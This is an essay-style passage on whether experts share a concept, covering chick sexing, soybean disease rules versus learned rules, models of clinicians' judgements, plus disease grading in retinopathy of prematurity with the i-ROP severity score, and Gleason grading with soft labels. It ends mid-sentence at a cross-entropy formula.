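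### Missing the same pictures

Similar accuracy is weak evidence that the novices had acquired the professionals' concept. As a better test, Biederman and Shiffrar checked whether the two groups failed on the same pictures. They calculated the share of each group that got each picture right, then correlated the two sets of 18 numbers. The correlation between novices and professionals was 0.21 before instruction and 0.82 afterwards.

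Two people who each sort 15 of the 18 pictures correctly may be using different cues, one the shape of the bead and the other its size. Their scores would not show this, because any good cue gives mostly right answers. Their mistakes are more informative, because different cues fail on different pictures. There are 816 ways to choose three pictures from 18, so if both people miss the same three, coincidence is a poor explanation.

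The novices' first attempt helps to rule out the explanation that some pictures are simply bad and everybody gets those wrong. The novices looked at the same pictures as the professionals, but their mistakes had little to do with the professionals' mistakes. They weren't guessing either, because in the group that received no sheet, scores per picture on the first and second attempts correlated at 0.87. These people were consistently applying an idea, mostly that a prominent bead means a male, which failed on males with small beads and on females with large ones. In the other group, the sheet seems to have replaced one concept with another. The instructed novices' second attempt resembled the professionals' answers (0.82) more than it resembled their own first attempt (0.63).

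It also correlated more strongly with the professionals' answers (0.82) than one half of the professional group did with the other half (0.57). Each half of the five-person group had only two or three people, so its average was noisy. Under the usual formula for scaling up from half a group to a whole one, the reliability of all five professionals' scores is about 2 × 0.57 / 1.57 ≈ 0.73. Even a perfect match to their concept would then be expected to correlate with their scores at no more than about √0.73 ≈ 0.85, by the correction for attenuation. The observed 0.82 is therefore nearly as high as this test could show.

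All these figures are rough because they come from only 18 pictures. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.57 to 0.93 for the 0.82, and about −0.28 to 0.62 for the 0.21. Biederman and Shiffrar also found their rule by studying the same 18 pictures they tested it on, so it may fit those pictures better than it fits chicks in general. This casts more doubt on the 84% than on the 0.82, because they did not use the professionals' mistakes to find the rule.

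In one of those mistakes, all five professionals took the same female for a male. The bead in that photograph lines up with the camera so that a concave surface looks convex. This is the error to expect from someone who relied on convexity, but not from someone who relied on, say, colour.

Researchers can compare a model with experts in the same way, by checking whether it fails on the cases that the experts get wrong. To do this, they need another source for the right answers, as there is for chicks. They also need hard cases, such as Canfield's awkward pictures, because experts who are right 99% of the time make almost no mistakes to compare. A model trained on the experts' labels may reproduce their mistakes because it has learned each kind of case separately, so matching mistakes are stronger evidence on kinds of case that were absent from the training data.

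### What the rule leaves out

The sexers whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed said they looked for the bead but also matched each chick to a "type". One counted 45 types of each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand. By their own estimates, it took them an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best, about 99.4%.

The last few percent mattered a great deal. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each error, so a sexer who was right less than 97.2% of the time would have owed the hatchery money. Biederman and Shiffrar think that in some rare types the convexity is not visible, and that sexers recognise these by details that are useless for ordinary chicks. If so, the professionals' concept is a short rule plus a long list of exceptions, and the instruction sheet contained only the rule. (Sexers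 also had a less admirable way of dealing with doubtful chicks, which was to put them in with the males and so bury the possible mistake. Even when dissection could settle every case, it did not get the chance to.)

Horsey doubts that the skill itself is special. People recognise a chair or a tiger just as quickly and are just as unable to explain how. Horsey instead tries to explain why chick sexing is so hard to learn, given that people kept poultry for thousands of years before someone in Japan found a usable cue in the 1920s. Horsey's answer is that we learn many patterns without noticing, but only among things we are already attending to, and nothing draws our attention to the right part of a chick. Training has to direct it there before unconscious learning can take over.

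Biederman and Shiffrar's results fit this well, since their sheet first explained where to look. But the novices were applying a rule they had just read, and the professionals may have been using a different method that fails on the same pictures. The experiment shows how novices perform when given the cue, but it did not test how professionals perform without it. One way to test that would be to alter only the shape of the bead in a picture and see whether the professionals' answers change.

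### Asking for rules or learning them from cases

In the 1970s, programmers who wanted a computer to give expert advice interviewed an expert and wrote down rules. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called this step the bottleneck of applied artificial intelligence. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reports that the bottleneck is worse for more complex skills, because experts can put less of them into words. The alternative was to collect cases that experts had already decided and have a program find the rules.

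A group at the University of Illinois tried both methods on soybean diseases. Michalski and Chilausky (1980, reprinted 1999), in *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*, reported that the rules learned from cases did better than the rules encoded from experts. Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, detail the resulting system, which described each plant by features that a grower could report without a laboratory, such as the month, the rainfall and the colour of any spots.

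For the first set of rules, plant pathologists explained how they diagnosed each disease, and the programmers turned the explanations into scores. Important signs counted for 80% of a score and confirming signs for 20%. For powdery mildew, the important signs were that it was August or September, the leaves were abnormal, and there was mildew on their upper surface. The confirming signs were low rainfall and a temperature that was at least normal. A plant with all the important signs but only one of the two confirming signs would score

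$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

The program listed the disease with the highest score first, followed by any others that came close.

For the second set, a program received a few hundred plants that pathologists had diagnosed, and it searched for combinations of features that separated the diseases. Michalski and colleagues then ran both sets on 340 cases:

| | Rules the experts stated | Rules learned from cases |
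|---|---|---|
| Correct disease listed first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease listed anywhere | 96.9% | 100% |
| Average number of alternatives | 2.90 | 2.64 |

Michie describes an earlier round of the work, in which the program learned from 307 cases and the group tested its rules and those of Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, on 376 new ones. Jacobsen's rules were right 83% of the time, and the program's rules got one plant wrong. Jacobsen worked on his rules until they reached 93%, then gave up and adopted the program's rules for his own reference.

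The second row of the table suggests what was wrong with the stated rules. They nearly always included the right disease, but often ranked another one above it. Perhaps a pathologist asked about downy mildew describes it without thinking to mention what distinguishes it from the sixteen other diseases in the system, whereas the program had to learn those differences.

The program learned its rules from the pathologists' own diagnoses, so the rules suggest that those diagnoses contained knowledge missing from the pathologists' explanations, not that a computer understood soybeans better than pathologists did. The program's concepts may still have differed from the pathologists'. Its rule for purple seed stain had two alternative parts, and a plant with normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size could fully satisfy the second, even if the seeds weren't purple. Such a rule can work well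 as long as no other disease on the list fits the same description.

The comparison also had two weaknesses. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, object that the learning program had some expert knowledge built into it, so the comparison was not purely between explanations and examples. The programmers also assumed the 80/20 weighting, so some of the stated rules' errors may have come from them rather than from the pathologists.

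The data had problems as well. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passed on a note by Marion Edwards, who had tried and failed to reproduce the results from the public copy of the data. That copy listed 144 plants as having a normal stem and also having fallen over, apparently because somebody had swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". Edwards also found that, for a disease called phyllosticta leaf spot, the experts' rule required normal or high rainfall while the learned rule required normal or low rainfall. The public data fitted the learned rule, but a second file from Michalski fitted the experts' rule, and Edwards could not tell which was correct. If the experts were right, the program had learned its rule from a recording error.

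Ben-David and Mandel ran a simpler test of their own, which examined only whether people could describe their judgements. Business students graded about a hundred imaginary lecturers from 0 to 4 on four attributes, such as teaching method and attitude towards students. Then they wrote down the rules they had used, which took most of them over an hour. The researchers fitted several kinds of model to 70% of each student's grades and kept the rest for testing.

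For the 14 students who finished both parts, the stated rules had an average squared error of 1.27, against 0.53 for a simple regression and 0.32 for a neural network. The network predicted each student's grades better than the student's own rules did. Even giving every lecturer the average grade would have done better than the stated rules, with a squared error of about 0.98, since the grades had a standard deviation of 0.99. The students were volunteers writing a first draft of rules about fictional lecturers, and only 14 of the 39 who did the grading also completed the rules to their own satisfaction. Real experts with more time might do better. But bad data can't explain the errors, because the rules were tested against the students' own grades.

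### When a copy of the expert beats the expert

Psychologists were fitting equations to people's judgements well before the soybean work. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked whether such an equation could be more accurate than the person it copied. The task was to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients, in the categories of the time, using their 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 patients on an 11-step scale. For each psychologist, Goldberg used regression to find the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

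The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions had one of 0.31. The best psychologist reached 0.39 and the best model 0.43. The models generally kept their advantage when Goldberg fitted them to a small set of patients and tested them on others.

A model can beat the person it copies because people are inconsistent, and the random fluctuations in their ratings only add error. The model keeps the psychologist's average policy and drops the fluctuations. But it also drops anything the psychologist knew that doesn't fit into a weighted sum. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

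$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{model}} = G R_e$$

Here $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses, and $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings. $G$ is the correlation between the two sums' predictions, and $C$ is the correlation between their errors. $C$ is positive if the psychologist has useful knowledge that no weighted sum of the scores captures.

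For the typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 0.31. The psychologist's inconsistency multiplies that by 0.77, which gives 0.24, and the second term adds about 0.05. So the psychologists knew something that the models left out, but it raised their accuracy by less than their inconsistency lowered it. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29, much of the inconsistency cancelled out, and the average rating was slightly more accurate than its own model, 0.35 against 0.33.

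The improvement from copying is also small beside what real outcomes can provide. A regression fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46. A model of a psychologist can't get there, because it faithfully preserves the psychologist's mistaken ideas about which scores matter. (Those diagnoses were themselves the labels of clinicians at seven hospitals and clinics, so the 0.46 is not quite a measure of truth either.)

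Goldberg warns against reading the weights in such a model as a description of how the psychologist thinks, and uses a word from a 1960 paper by Paul Hoffman, "paramorphic", for models that predict a person's judgements without necessarily working the way the person does. The model's success against the psychologist doesn't show that its weights describe the psychologist's thinking. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) presents evidence that weighted sums can beat clinical intuition even when every score has the same weight, and equal weights are not a plausible description of how a clinician thinks.

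A good fit to the judgements themselves is not enough either. Imagine a psychologist who calls a patient psychotic only if two scores are both high. Suppose that each score is high in half of the patients, independently of the other. A weighted sum of the two scores then predicts the psychologist's verdicts with a correlation of 0.82, higher than the 0.77 for Goldberg's typical clinician, even though the psychologist never adds the scores. Many clinicians of the time believed that they read MMPI profiles this way, as patterns rather than sums. One could test whether a particular clinician does so by presenting profiles in which only one of the two scores is high. The weighted sum places these patients halfway between those with two low scores and those with two high scores, whereas the imaginary psychologist would treat them exactly like patients with two low scores.

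## Plus disease: experts who rank alike and classify differently

Retinopathy of prematurity is an eye disease in premature babies. The blood vessels of the retina normally finish growing around a baby's due date, so a premature baby's are still incomplete and may grow abnormally. Brown, Campbell and colleagues (2018) report in *Automated Diagnosis of Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* that the disease affects about two-thirds of premature babies who weigh under 1,250 grams at birth. Most cases are mild and clear up within months, but 5% to 10% become severe, and the retina may then detach and leave the child permanently blind. Laser treatment or an injection into the eye can often prevent this if given in time.

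Doctors decide whom to treat largely by looking at the vessels at the back of the eye. As the disease gets worse, the arteries twist and the veins swell, and past a certain point doctors call this *plus disease*. In the 1980s an international panel chose a photograph to define that point. An eye has plus disease if its arteries are at least as twisted, and its veins at least as swollen, as those in the photograph. According to a review by the American Academy of Ophthalmology, later trials required that much change in at least two quadrants of the retina. In 2005 another panel added a middle category, *pre-plus*, for vessels that are abnormal but don't meet the standard for plus disease.

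A diagnosis of plus disease can determine whether a baby needs urgent treatment. Doctors also record how far from the centre of the retina the disease lies (its zone) and how far it has advanced (its stage). According to Montefiore Einstein, a hospital system in New York, a baby with stage 3 disease in zone 2 needs treatment within 48 to 72 hours if plus disease is present, but only close observation if it is not.

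Plus disease is defined by how the retinal vessels look, so there is no separate test that can settle a disagreement about it, the way a hatchery could settle a disagreement about a chick's sex by dissecting the chick. Blindness could serve as a rough external check, but doctors treat the eyes they are worried about, so nobody learns what would have happened to those eyes without treatment.

Doctors do disagree about the diagnosis. In one large trial, the investigators had trained together, were certified in diagnosing the disease and attended regular sessions to keep their standards aligned. When one judged that a baby's disease had reached the level for treatment, a second examined the baby and disagreed in 12% of cases. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's review also describes a study in which 22 experts classified 34 photographs. They all agreed on four. One photograph got eleven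 votes for plus, ten for pre-plus and one for "cannot determine".

### A definition that experts don't follow

The Academy's review raises the questions of which vessels in a photograph should count, whether severe twisting is enough without swelling, and whether twisted veins and swollen arteries matter too. Each expert has presumably answered these questions, though perhaps not consciously.

Hewing, Kaufman and colleagues (2013), in *Plus disease in retinopathy of prematurity: qualitative analysis of diagnostic process*, filmed six experts as they diagnosed seven images, thinking aloud and marking the features they relied on. All six considered twisted arteries and swollen veins, the two signs in the definition. Some also considered twisted veins, swollen arteries or features further out in the retina. When the experts diagnosed the images again using only the two official signs, five of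 the six departed from their earlier diagnoses. Some of that may be noise, since experts also change their answers without being given a rule, but a doctor who was already applying the definition should have had little to change. Brown and colleagues note that experts explain these diagnoses with terms such as "experience" and "clinical judgment", which doesn't help others reproduce them.

Campbell, Ataer-Cansizoglu and colleagues (2016), in *Expert diagnosis of plus disease in retinopathy of prematurity*, tried to find out what experts respond to without asking them. They built a classifier that measured the vessels in 77 images, after somebody had traced the vessels by hand, and they varied what the classifier could see. Sometimes it got only the arteries or only the veins. Sometimes it got only a circle around the optic disc, the spot where the vessels enter the eye. Then they checked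 how often it matched the reference standard, a diagnosis that combined several experts' judgements:

| What the classifier could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Twisting of arteries and veins, widest view | 95% |
| Twisting of arteries only | 90% or less |
| A view about as wide as the standard photograph | 85% or less |

The definition of plus disease doesn't mention twisted veins or the outer part of the picture, yet both helped. Eleven experts classified 73 of the images and matched the reference standard 87% of the time on average.

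This is suggestive, but it has the same weakness as a probe. Information in the outer retina can predict the experts' labels even if the experts didn't use it, for instance if vessels that twist near the edge also tend to twist in the middle. The sample is also small, at 77 images, so five percentage points is about four images.

A better test is to show experts images without the outer retina, and Rao, Jonsson and colleagues (2012) had already done this in *Plus disease in retinopathy of prematurity*. They cropped 15 wide-angle images to a medium and a narrow view, adjusted the magnification, and gave all 45 versions to 13 experts. At least 70% of the experts agreed on a diagnosis for eight of the wide images, but for only three of the narrow ones. The official photograph, which is meant to help doctors agree, has a narrow view, the kind on which the experts agreed least.

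The two-quadrant rule has a similar problem. Physician's Weekly summarises a study in which six readers diagnosed 197 images, once from the whole eye and once from each quadrant separately. Judging by quadrant follows the rule more literally, but the readers agreed with one another less when they did it, and four of the six found less plus disease. This is consistent with Polanyi's view that attending to the parts spoils the skilled perception of a whole. Another possible explanation is that a single quadrant contains less information than the whole image.

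Doctors may also use information that no single photograph contains. Cole, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Variability in Plus Disease Diagnosis using Single and Serial Images*, showed seven specialists the latest image of each of 15 eyes, and then a series of three images taken one to three weeks apart. After seeing the series, the specialists changed 24 diagnoses, 18 of them towards more severe disease. Two specialists who were already inclined to severe diagnoses made 15 of these changes. Some doctors seem to treat fast-moving disease as more severe. That may well be sensible, but it is a different concept from the one in the definition.

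### The same order, different lines

Experts agree much better when they rank cases than when they classify them as "plus disease" or not, so their disagreement about classification may not mean that they are using the name for several different concepts.

In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) had six experts classify 34 images as plus, pre-plus or normal. The experts also compared the images in pairs and picked the more severe one, and the researchers used Elo ratings to turn each expert's choices into a ranking. The mean weighted kappa between experts' classifications was 0.27, and for one pair of experts it was 0.06. The mean correlation between their rankings was 0.84, and no pair fell below 0.74.

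The gap between 0.27 and 0.84 arises partly because kappa and correlation are different scales. If two experts' impressions of severity follow bell curves and correlate at 0.84, and each expert calls the worse half of the images abnormal, they will agree on about 82% of the images, which gives a kappa of about 0.63. Imperfect agreement about severity could therefore lower kappa to roughly 0.6 by itself, but something else must explain the further drop to 0.27.

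Different thresholds are the obvious explanation for why experts rank the images alike but classify them differently, though the method probably contributes too. An expert who compares every possible pair looks at each of the 34 images 33 times, so her random errors mostly cancel out in the ranking, whereas she classifies each image after looking at it only once.

Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016) give more direct evidence for thresholds in a companion paper, also called *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*. They ordered the images by severity and checked where each of eight experts switched from "normal" to "pre-plus" and from "pre-plus" to "plus". Each expert had her own consistent switching points. The researchers also fitted a statistical model in which a label depends only on the image and the expert, so it does not allow for an expert seeing one particular image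 differently. It explained 82% of the variation in the labels for a set of 100 images and 66% for a set of 34. Much of that must come from the images alone, since some eyes are healthier than others, but the difference between experts was also statistically significant. The third of the variation left unexplained in the smaller set could include both noise and some real disagreement about the concept.

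Ranking the images doesn't seem to require an ophthalmologist. When experts and non-experts, two of whom were not physicians, ranked the 100 images by comparing them, their rankings correlated at 0.97.

### Seven images that tell another story

Hewing and colleagues also asked their six experts to rank the images by severity, and got a very different result. The mean correlation between pairs of experts was 0.33, and for one pair it was slightly below zero.

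With only seven images, two experts whose true correlation was 0.84 could easily show a correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 1. But 0.33 is the average over 15 pairs of experts, and an average varies less than a single pair's correlation, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the low figure.

The seven eyes may also have been too similar. Experts who can reliably tell a healthy eye from a severely diseased one may still disagree about the order of two borderline eyes. In a simple model where each expert sees the true severity plus some random error, a correlation of 0.84 falls to 0.33 if the spread of severity shrinks to just under a third of its original size. The experts' votes are consistent with a selection of mostly borderline eyes, because at most one of the seven images can have received a unanimous diagnosis.

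The third possibility is that these experts judged by different features, as their own commentary suggests. I would not rule this out for the others either, since a high rank correlation is weaker evidence of a shared concept than it looks. Twisted arteries and swollen veins usually appear together, so an expert who goes only by arteries and another who goes only by veins would rank most sets of eyes in nearly the same order. Their rankings would differ much only for eyes with badly twisted arteries and normal veins, or the reverse. We would learn more about the concept by asking experts to rank photographs of such eyes than by adding another hundred ordinary photographs.

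For the usual run of eyes, though, the larger samples are better evidence than Hewing's seven, and they agree with one another.

### Turning the judgement into a number

If experts agree on how severe cases are relative to each other but disagree on the cutoffs between categories, a model should learn severity. The best-known attempt at this is the i-ROP system, from a consortium of eight hospitals and universities.

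Brown and colleagues trained it on 5,511 photographs in two steps. The first network turns the photograph into a map of the probability that each pixel belongs to a blood vessel, which removes differences in lighting and pigment. The second network uses the map to produce probabilities for normal, pre-plus and plus. Its training labels combined three graders' independent readings of the images with the diagnosis of a doctor who had examined the baby.

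Redd and colleagues then condensed the three probabilities into one *vascular severity score* from 1 to 9, as *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* recounts. Count normal as 1, pre-plus as 5 and plus as 9, and average them by probability:

$$s = 1\cdot p_{\text{normal}} + 5\cdot p_{\text{pre-plus}} + 9\cdot p_{\text{plus}}$$

An eye that the network rates as equally likely to be pre-plus or plus scores 7. This is a slightly odd way to measure severity, because it treats uncertainty between two categories as a position between them. An eye rated 50% likely to be normal and 50% likely to be plus would score 5, the same as an eye rated 100% likely to be pre-plus. In practice the network rarely seems to divide the probabilities that way. It made nine mistakes on a test set of 100 images, and none of them swapped normal and plus.

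There is also some evidence that the network found the continuum for itself. Nobody told it that pre-plus lies between the other two, since it learned the three labels as unordered names. Yet when Brown and colleagues drew a map of its internal features, the normal eyes and the plus eyes formed two clusters with the pre-plus eyes as a bridge between them. (That kind of map is easy to over-read. Still, the bridge could have been a third island.)

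They also varied the network's threshold for plus disease from strict to lenient, and plotted the share of real cases it caught against its false alarm rate. Most of the eight experts tested fell on or near this curve. So adjusting this one threshold lets the network roughly match the rates of misses and false alarms of most of these experts. The network may still miss different eyes than the expert does, which the curve can't show.

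The network matched the reference standard on 91 of the 100 images, compared with an average of 82 for the experts. I would not read much into this difference, because the network was trained on thousands of labels made by the same procedure as the reference standard. It could have learned that procedure's thresholds, while the experts used their own.

*Siamese neural networks for continuous disease severity evaluation and change detection* (2020) describes a network trained instead on pairs of images. Two copies of the network each take one image, and training pushes their outputs apart when the images have different grades. The researchers score a new eye by measuring how far its output lies from those of a pool of normal eyes. These scores correlated at 0.87 with experts' severity rankings. They tracked the rankings within each category as well as between categories, even though the category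 labels used for training don't show which of two pre-plus eyes is worse.

*Artificial Intelligence for Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2022) reports a broader check on the i-ROP score. Thirty-four members of the committee that writes the international classification labelled 30 photographs for plus disease. The score correlated with their average label at 0.90, and the experts' own severity rankings correlated with each other at 0.88. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because an average of many people is easier to match than one person. If any two experts correlate at 0.88, a typical expert should correlate with the average of the other 33 at about 0.94. By that rough standard, the score agrees with the committee slightly less than a typical member does, though with 30 images the difference could be chance.

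The score also rose with the stage of the disease, which a doctor had determined by examining the baby's eye. This result is more interesting because stage, though still an expert's judgement, concerns a different part of the eye. It therefore gives some assurance that the score tracks the disease and not only the habits of people who label photographs.

One worry here is what the labels refer to. *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* (Kian Ara, Kubíček and colleagues, 2026) used photographs labelled by clinical case. If the doctor diagnosed plus disease after looking at all of a baby's images, every one of those images was labelled "plus". Two ophthalmologists then graded 30 of the photographs one at a time. They agreed with each other on 26, and each gave the same severity grade on all ten images that they saw twice. But of the 18 images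 labelled plus, one called 14 healthy and the other called 17 healthy. Both were excellent readers by the usual measures of reliability, but they were judging single photographs, while the labels recorded a diagnosis of the whole case.

A network trained on the same kind of labels separated plus from non-plus images well in babies who were not in its training data. However, the test images came from only eight babies, three with plus disease and five without. The network may have detected signs too faint for the ophthalmologists to see, or it may have used differences between the two groups of babies that were unrelated to the disease.

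### Where the line sits, and when it moves

Once images are ranked by severity, researchers can check where doctors set the threshold for plus disease and whether it shifts over time. *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Moleta, Campbell and colleagues, 2017) compared the labels that one group of experts gave 34 images in 2007 with those that another group gave the same images in 2016. Thirty of the 34 received a more severe average label in 2016. The two groups ranked the images in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94, but the 2016 experts had a lower threshold for plus disease. They agreed with one another no better than the 2007 experts had, with a mean weighted kappa of 0.22 compared with 0.36.

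Nobody seems to know why the threshold moved. The shift matters because the case for treatment rests on trials from the 1980s to the early 2000s, in which doctors diagnosed plus disease by the standards of the time. If today's doctors diagnose it in milder cases, they are treating some babies who would not have qualified for those trials. The shift also matters for any model trained on experts' labels. The i-ROP system learned from images taken between 2011 and 2016, and its cut-offs will stay the same when experts' thresholds change.

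*Variability in Plus Disease* (Choi, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used the score to examine real treatment decisions, covering the 168 eyes in which 11 doctors had diagnosed plus disease at the bedside and started treatment. The median score was high, at 8.5, but some scores were as low as 1.1, close to the healthiest possible. One doctor routinely diagnosed plus disease at lower scores than the others did.

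A doctor treated that eye. The doctor or the network may have made a mistake, or the doctor may have seen something that wasn't visible in the photograph or had other reasons for concern. The score is useful for finding such cases, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

A study from Norway suggests that regional differences in treatment don't always come from different thresholds for plus disease. One region had treated more babies for retinopathy of prematurity than known risk factors could explain, and a low threshold for plus disease was a plausible reason. The Ophthalmologist's *ROP Variability Across Norway* (2026) reports that Austeng and colleagues tested this by having all 15 of the country's ophthalmologists who make these treatment decisions grade 180 images. The doctors from that region were, if anything, less ready to diagnose plus disease than their colleagues. Agreement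 was good across the country for clearly normal eyes and clear plus disease, and weaker near the boundaries. The doctors knew about the regional difference beforehand, which might have made some of them more careful, and the study didn't test how they judge stage. The regional difference remains unexplained. However, Brown and colleagues cite an international trial in which differences over plus disease did lead to differences over who needed treatment.

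### What happens when experts see the score

Coyner, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Generated Vascular Severity Score Improved Plus Disease Diagnosis*, asked 11 experts to diagnose 150 eye examinations and rate the severity of each from 1 to 9. A month later, the experts repeated the task with the i-ROP severity score in front of them. Their mean weighted kappa rose from 0.69 to 0.81.

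Showing eleven people the same number will make their answers more similar, even if the number came from a dice roll.

The kappa measures each expert's agreement with a reference standard, not with the other experts, so that objection isn't fatal. The standard came from three experts' separate readings and the diagnosis of a doctor who had examined the baby. Random scores would have made the eleven experts agree more with one another but less with the standard, so the actual score must carry information about the standard.

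A subtler version of the objection still holds. The i-ROP system learned from reference diagnoses made in the same way as those used to mark the experts' answers. If those diagnoses lean towards a particular threshold, the score will too, and experts who follow the score will move towards that threshold and be marked as more accurate. The experiment can't distinguish experts who have become more accurate from experts who have adopted one research consortium's threshold.

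The experts' severity estimates offer a partial test. Coyner and colleagues calculated how often an eye with plus disease gets a higher estimate than an eye without it, which does not depend on where anyone puts the threshold. This rose from 94% to 98%, so the experts' ordering of the eyes improved too, which a shift in threshold alone couldn't have caused. But an expert who copied the score as her estimate would also have improved if the score orders eyes well.

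Doctors in other fields do copy bad numbers from a model, at least to some extent. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment by Jabbour's team in which clinicians made three kinds of diagnosis, unrelated to the eye, with help from an AI model. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own, about 3 percentage points more often with a standard model, and only 62% of the time with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Showing them the model's explanations didn't significantly help.

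The experts may also have needed a better scale more than they needed an answer. In *P Score*, Binenbaum, Stahl and colleagues (2024) gave 30 ophthalmologists nine reference photographs in order of severity and asked them to pick the closest match for each of 150 images. The ophthalmologists had no AI output or other information about the images. Their agreement was 0.75, on a statistic where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 when they used the three categories. Some improvement is expected, because nine steps lose less information than three. But this improvement can't have come from everyone seeing the same number. Some of the improvement in Coyner's study may also have come from the finer scale, since the experts there used nine points too.

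The study that would settle the matter is not hard to design. Give experts archived images with the true score on some and a score two points too high or too low on others, and see how far their diagnoses follow. An expert who uses the score as one piece of evidence should resist when the picture plainly contradicts it. Coyner and colleagues had no such condition, and no group that graded the images a second time without the score, so practice might explain part of the gain as well. (Two of the authors, Campbell and Chan, co-founded Siloam Vision, the company behind the system, as Cole and colleagues disclose. A test by somebody else would be welcome.)

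Brown and colleagues compare a continuous score to blood pressure, which doctors are used to weighing alongside other facts. Such a score would show whether an eye had worsened since last week even if it was pre-plus both times. But somebody still has to decide what score calls for laser treatment, and experts' labels are a poor guide because the cut-off is what the experts disagree about. Binenbaum and colleagues have added their nine photographs to the international classification for everyday use, and say that the P score is not yet meant to replace the plus diagnosis in treatment decisions. Choi and colleagues suggest applying the score to data from clinical trials. Trials record the babies' outcomes, so they could show how severe the vessels have to be before treatment does more good than waiting.

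## Prostate cancer grading: training on the disagreement itself

The i-ROP system turned ophthalmologists' disagreements into positions on a single scale. A group working on prostate cancer instead trained a model to reproduce graders' disagreements directly.

Pathologists judge how aggressive a prostate cancer is by looking at thin slices of it under a microscope. Normal prostate tissue contains orderly glands, and aggressive cancers lose that order. Donald Gleason's grading system sorts tissue into patterns from 1, the most gland-like, to 5, the least. Later revisions merged patterns 1 and 2 into pattern 3, leaving patterns 3 to 5. The Gleason score is the sum of two patterns, so it runs from 6 to 10. The boundary between patterns 3 and 4 matters a lot but is hard to draw when the glands are poorly formed, according to the review *The evolution of prostate cancer grading*.

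Most AI models for this task predict the pattern or the score straight from the image. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, wanted a model that gives reasons a pathologist would recognise. Their model, GleasonXAI, works like a concept bottleneck. For each pixel it predicts named tissue features, and those predictions alone determine the Gleason pattern. There are nine features, which they call *explanations*:

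| Pattern | Explanation | What the pathologist sees | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Individual glands | Glands separate from one another | 0.71 |
| 3 | Compressed glands | Squeezed or angular glands | 0.15 |
| 4 | Cribriform glands | A sheet of cells with several openings | 0.43 |
| 4 | Glomeruloid glands | A tuft of cells inside a gland | 0.33 |
| 4 | Poorly formed glands | Fused glands, or glands without a clear outline | 0.53 |
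| 5 | Cords | Cells in rows | 0.53 |
| 5 | Groups of tumour cells | Solid clusters | 0.55 |
| 5 | Single cells | Scattered cells with no gland | 0.18 |
| 5 | Comedonecrosis | Dead cells in the centre of a cluster | 0.35 |

The last column, taken from the preprint of the same title (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2024), shows Fleiss' kappa for whether pathologists used the explanation anywhere in an image. For individual glands, the average within groups of three pathologists was lower, at 0.61. The published text gives the lowest value, 0.145, for single cells instead of compressed glands, but the results for each group match the table.

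### Finer words, less agreement

The dataset has 1,015 images of small round tissue samples. Fifty-four pathologists from ten countries took part, with a median of 15 years' experience. Three of them described each image by outlining areas and choosing from about thirty *sub-explanations*, such as slit-like openings in the glands. Each sub-explanation belongs to one explanation, and each explanation belongs to one pattern, so Mittmann and colleagues could compare the same labels at three levels of detail:

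| Share of tissue pixels | All three agree | Two agree | Majority exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleason patterns | 61.3% | 36.2% | 97.5% |
| Explanations | 45.4% | 41.1% | 86.4% |
| Sub-explanations | 30.0% | 37.8% | 67.8% |

Part of this fall is due to the larger number of labels. Three people choosing at random among four labels (the three patterns and benign tissue) would produce a majority on 62.5% of pixels, compared with 28% for ten labels. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell, from between 0.68 and 0.79 for the patterns to close to zero for many sub-explanations. For example, whether one pathologist noted an "irregular distribution" of gland openings was almost no help in predicting whether another would.

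The format also creates some disagreement. Each pathologist's map holds one label per pixel, so where two of her labels overlap, the later one generally replaces the earlier. Two pathologists who both noticed slit-like openings and fused glands could be recorded as disagreeing, much like the procurement experts who had to choose one category when two were right. Other disagreements are about where an area ends. In 65% of the pixels where all three pathologists chose different explanations, one of them had chosen benign tissue, and the other two had usually chosen explanations of the same Gleason pattern.

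### Three votes on one pixel

Suppose two pathologists label a pixel "poorly formed glands" and a third labels it "individual glands". A majority vote keeps only the first label, while a soft label records both, as 2/3 and 1/3. Adding up the shares within each pattern gives 2/3 for pattern 4 and 1/3 for pattern 3.

If the three annotators had labeled the pixel "individual", "poorly formed" and "cribriform", there would be no majority explanation, and a model trained on majority labels could not use the pixel. The soft label would still assign 2/3 to pattern 4, because two of the three explanations belong to it.

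Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The usual choice is *cross-entropy*, which for the first pixel is

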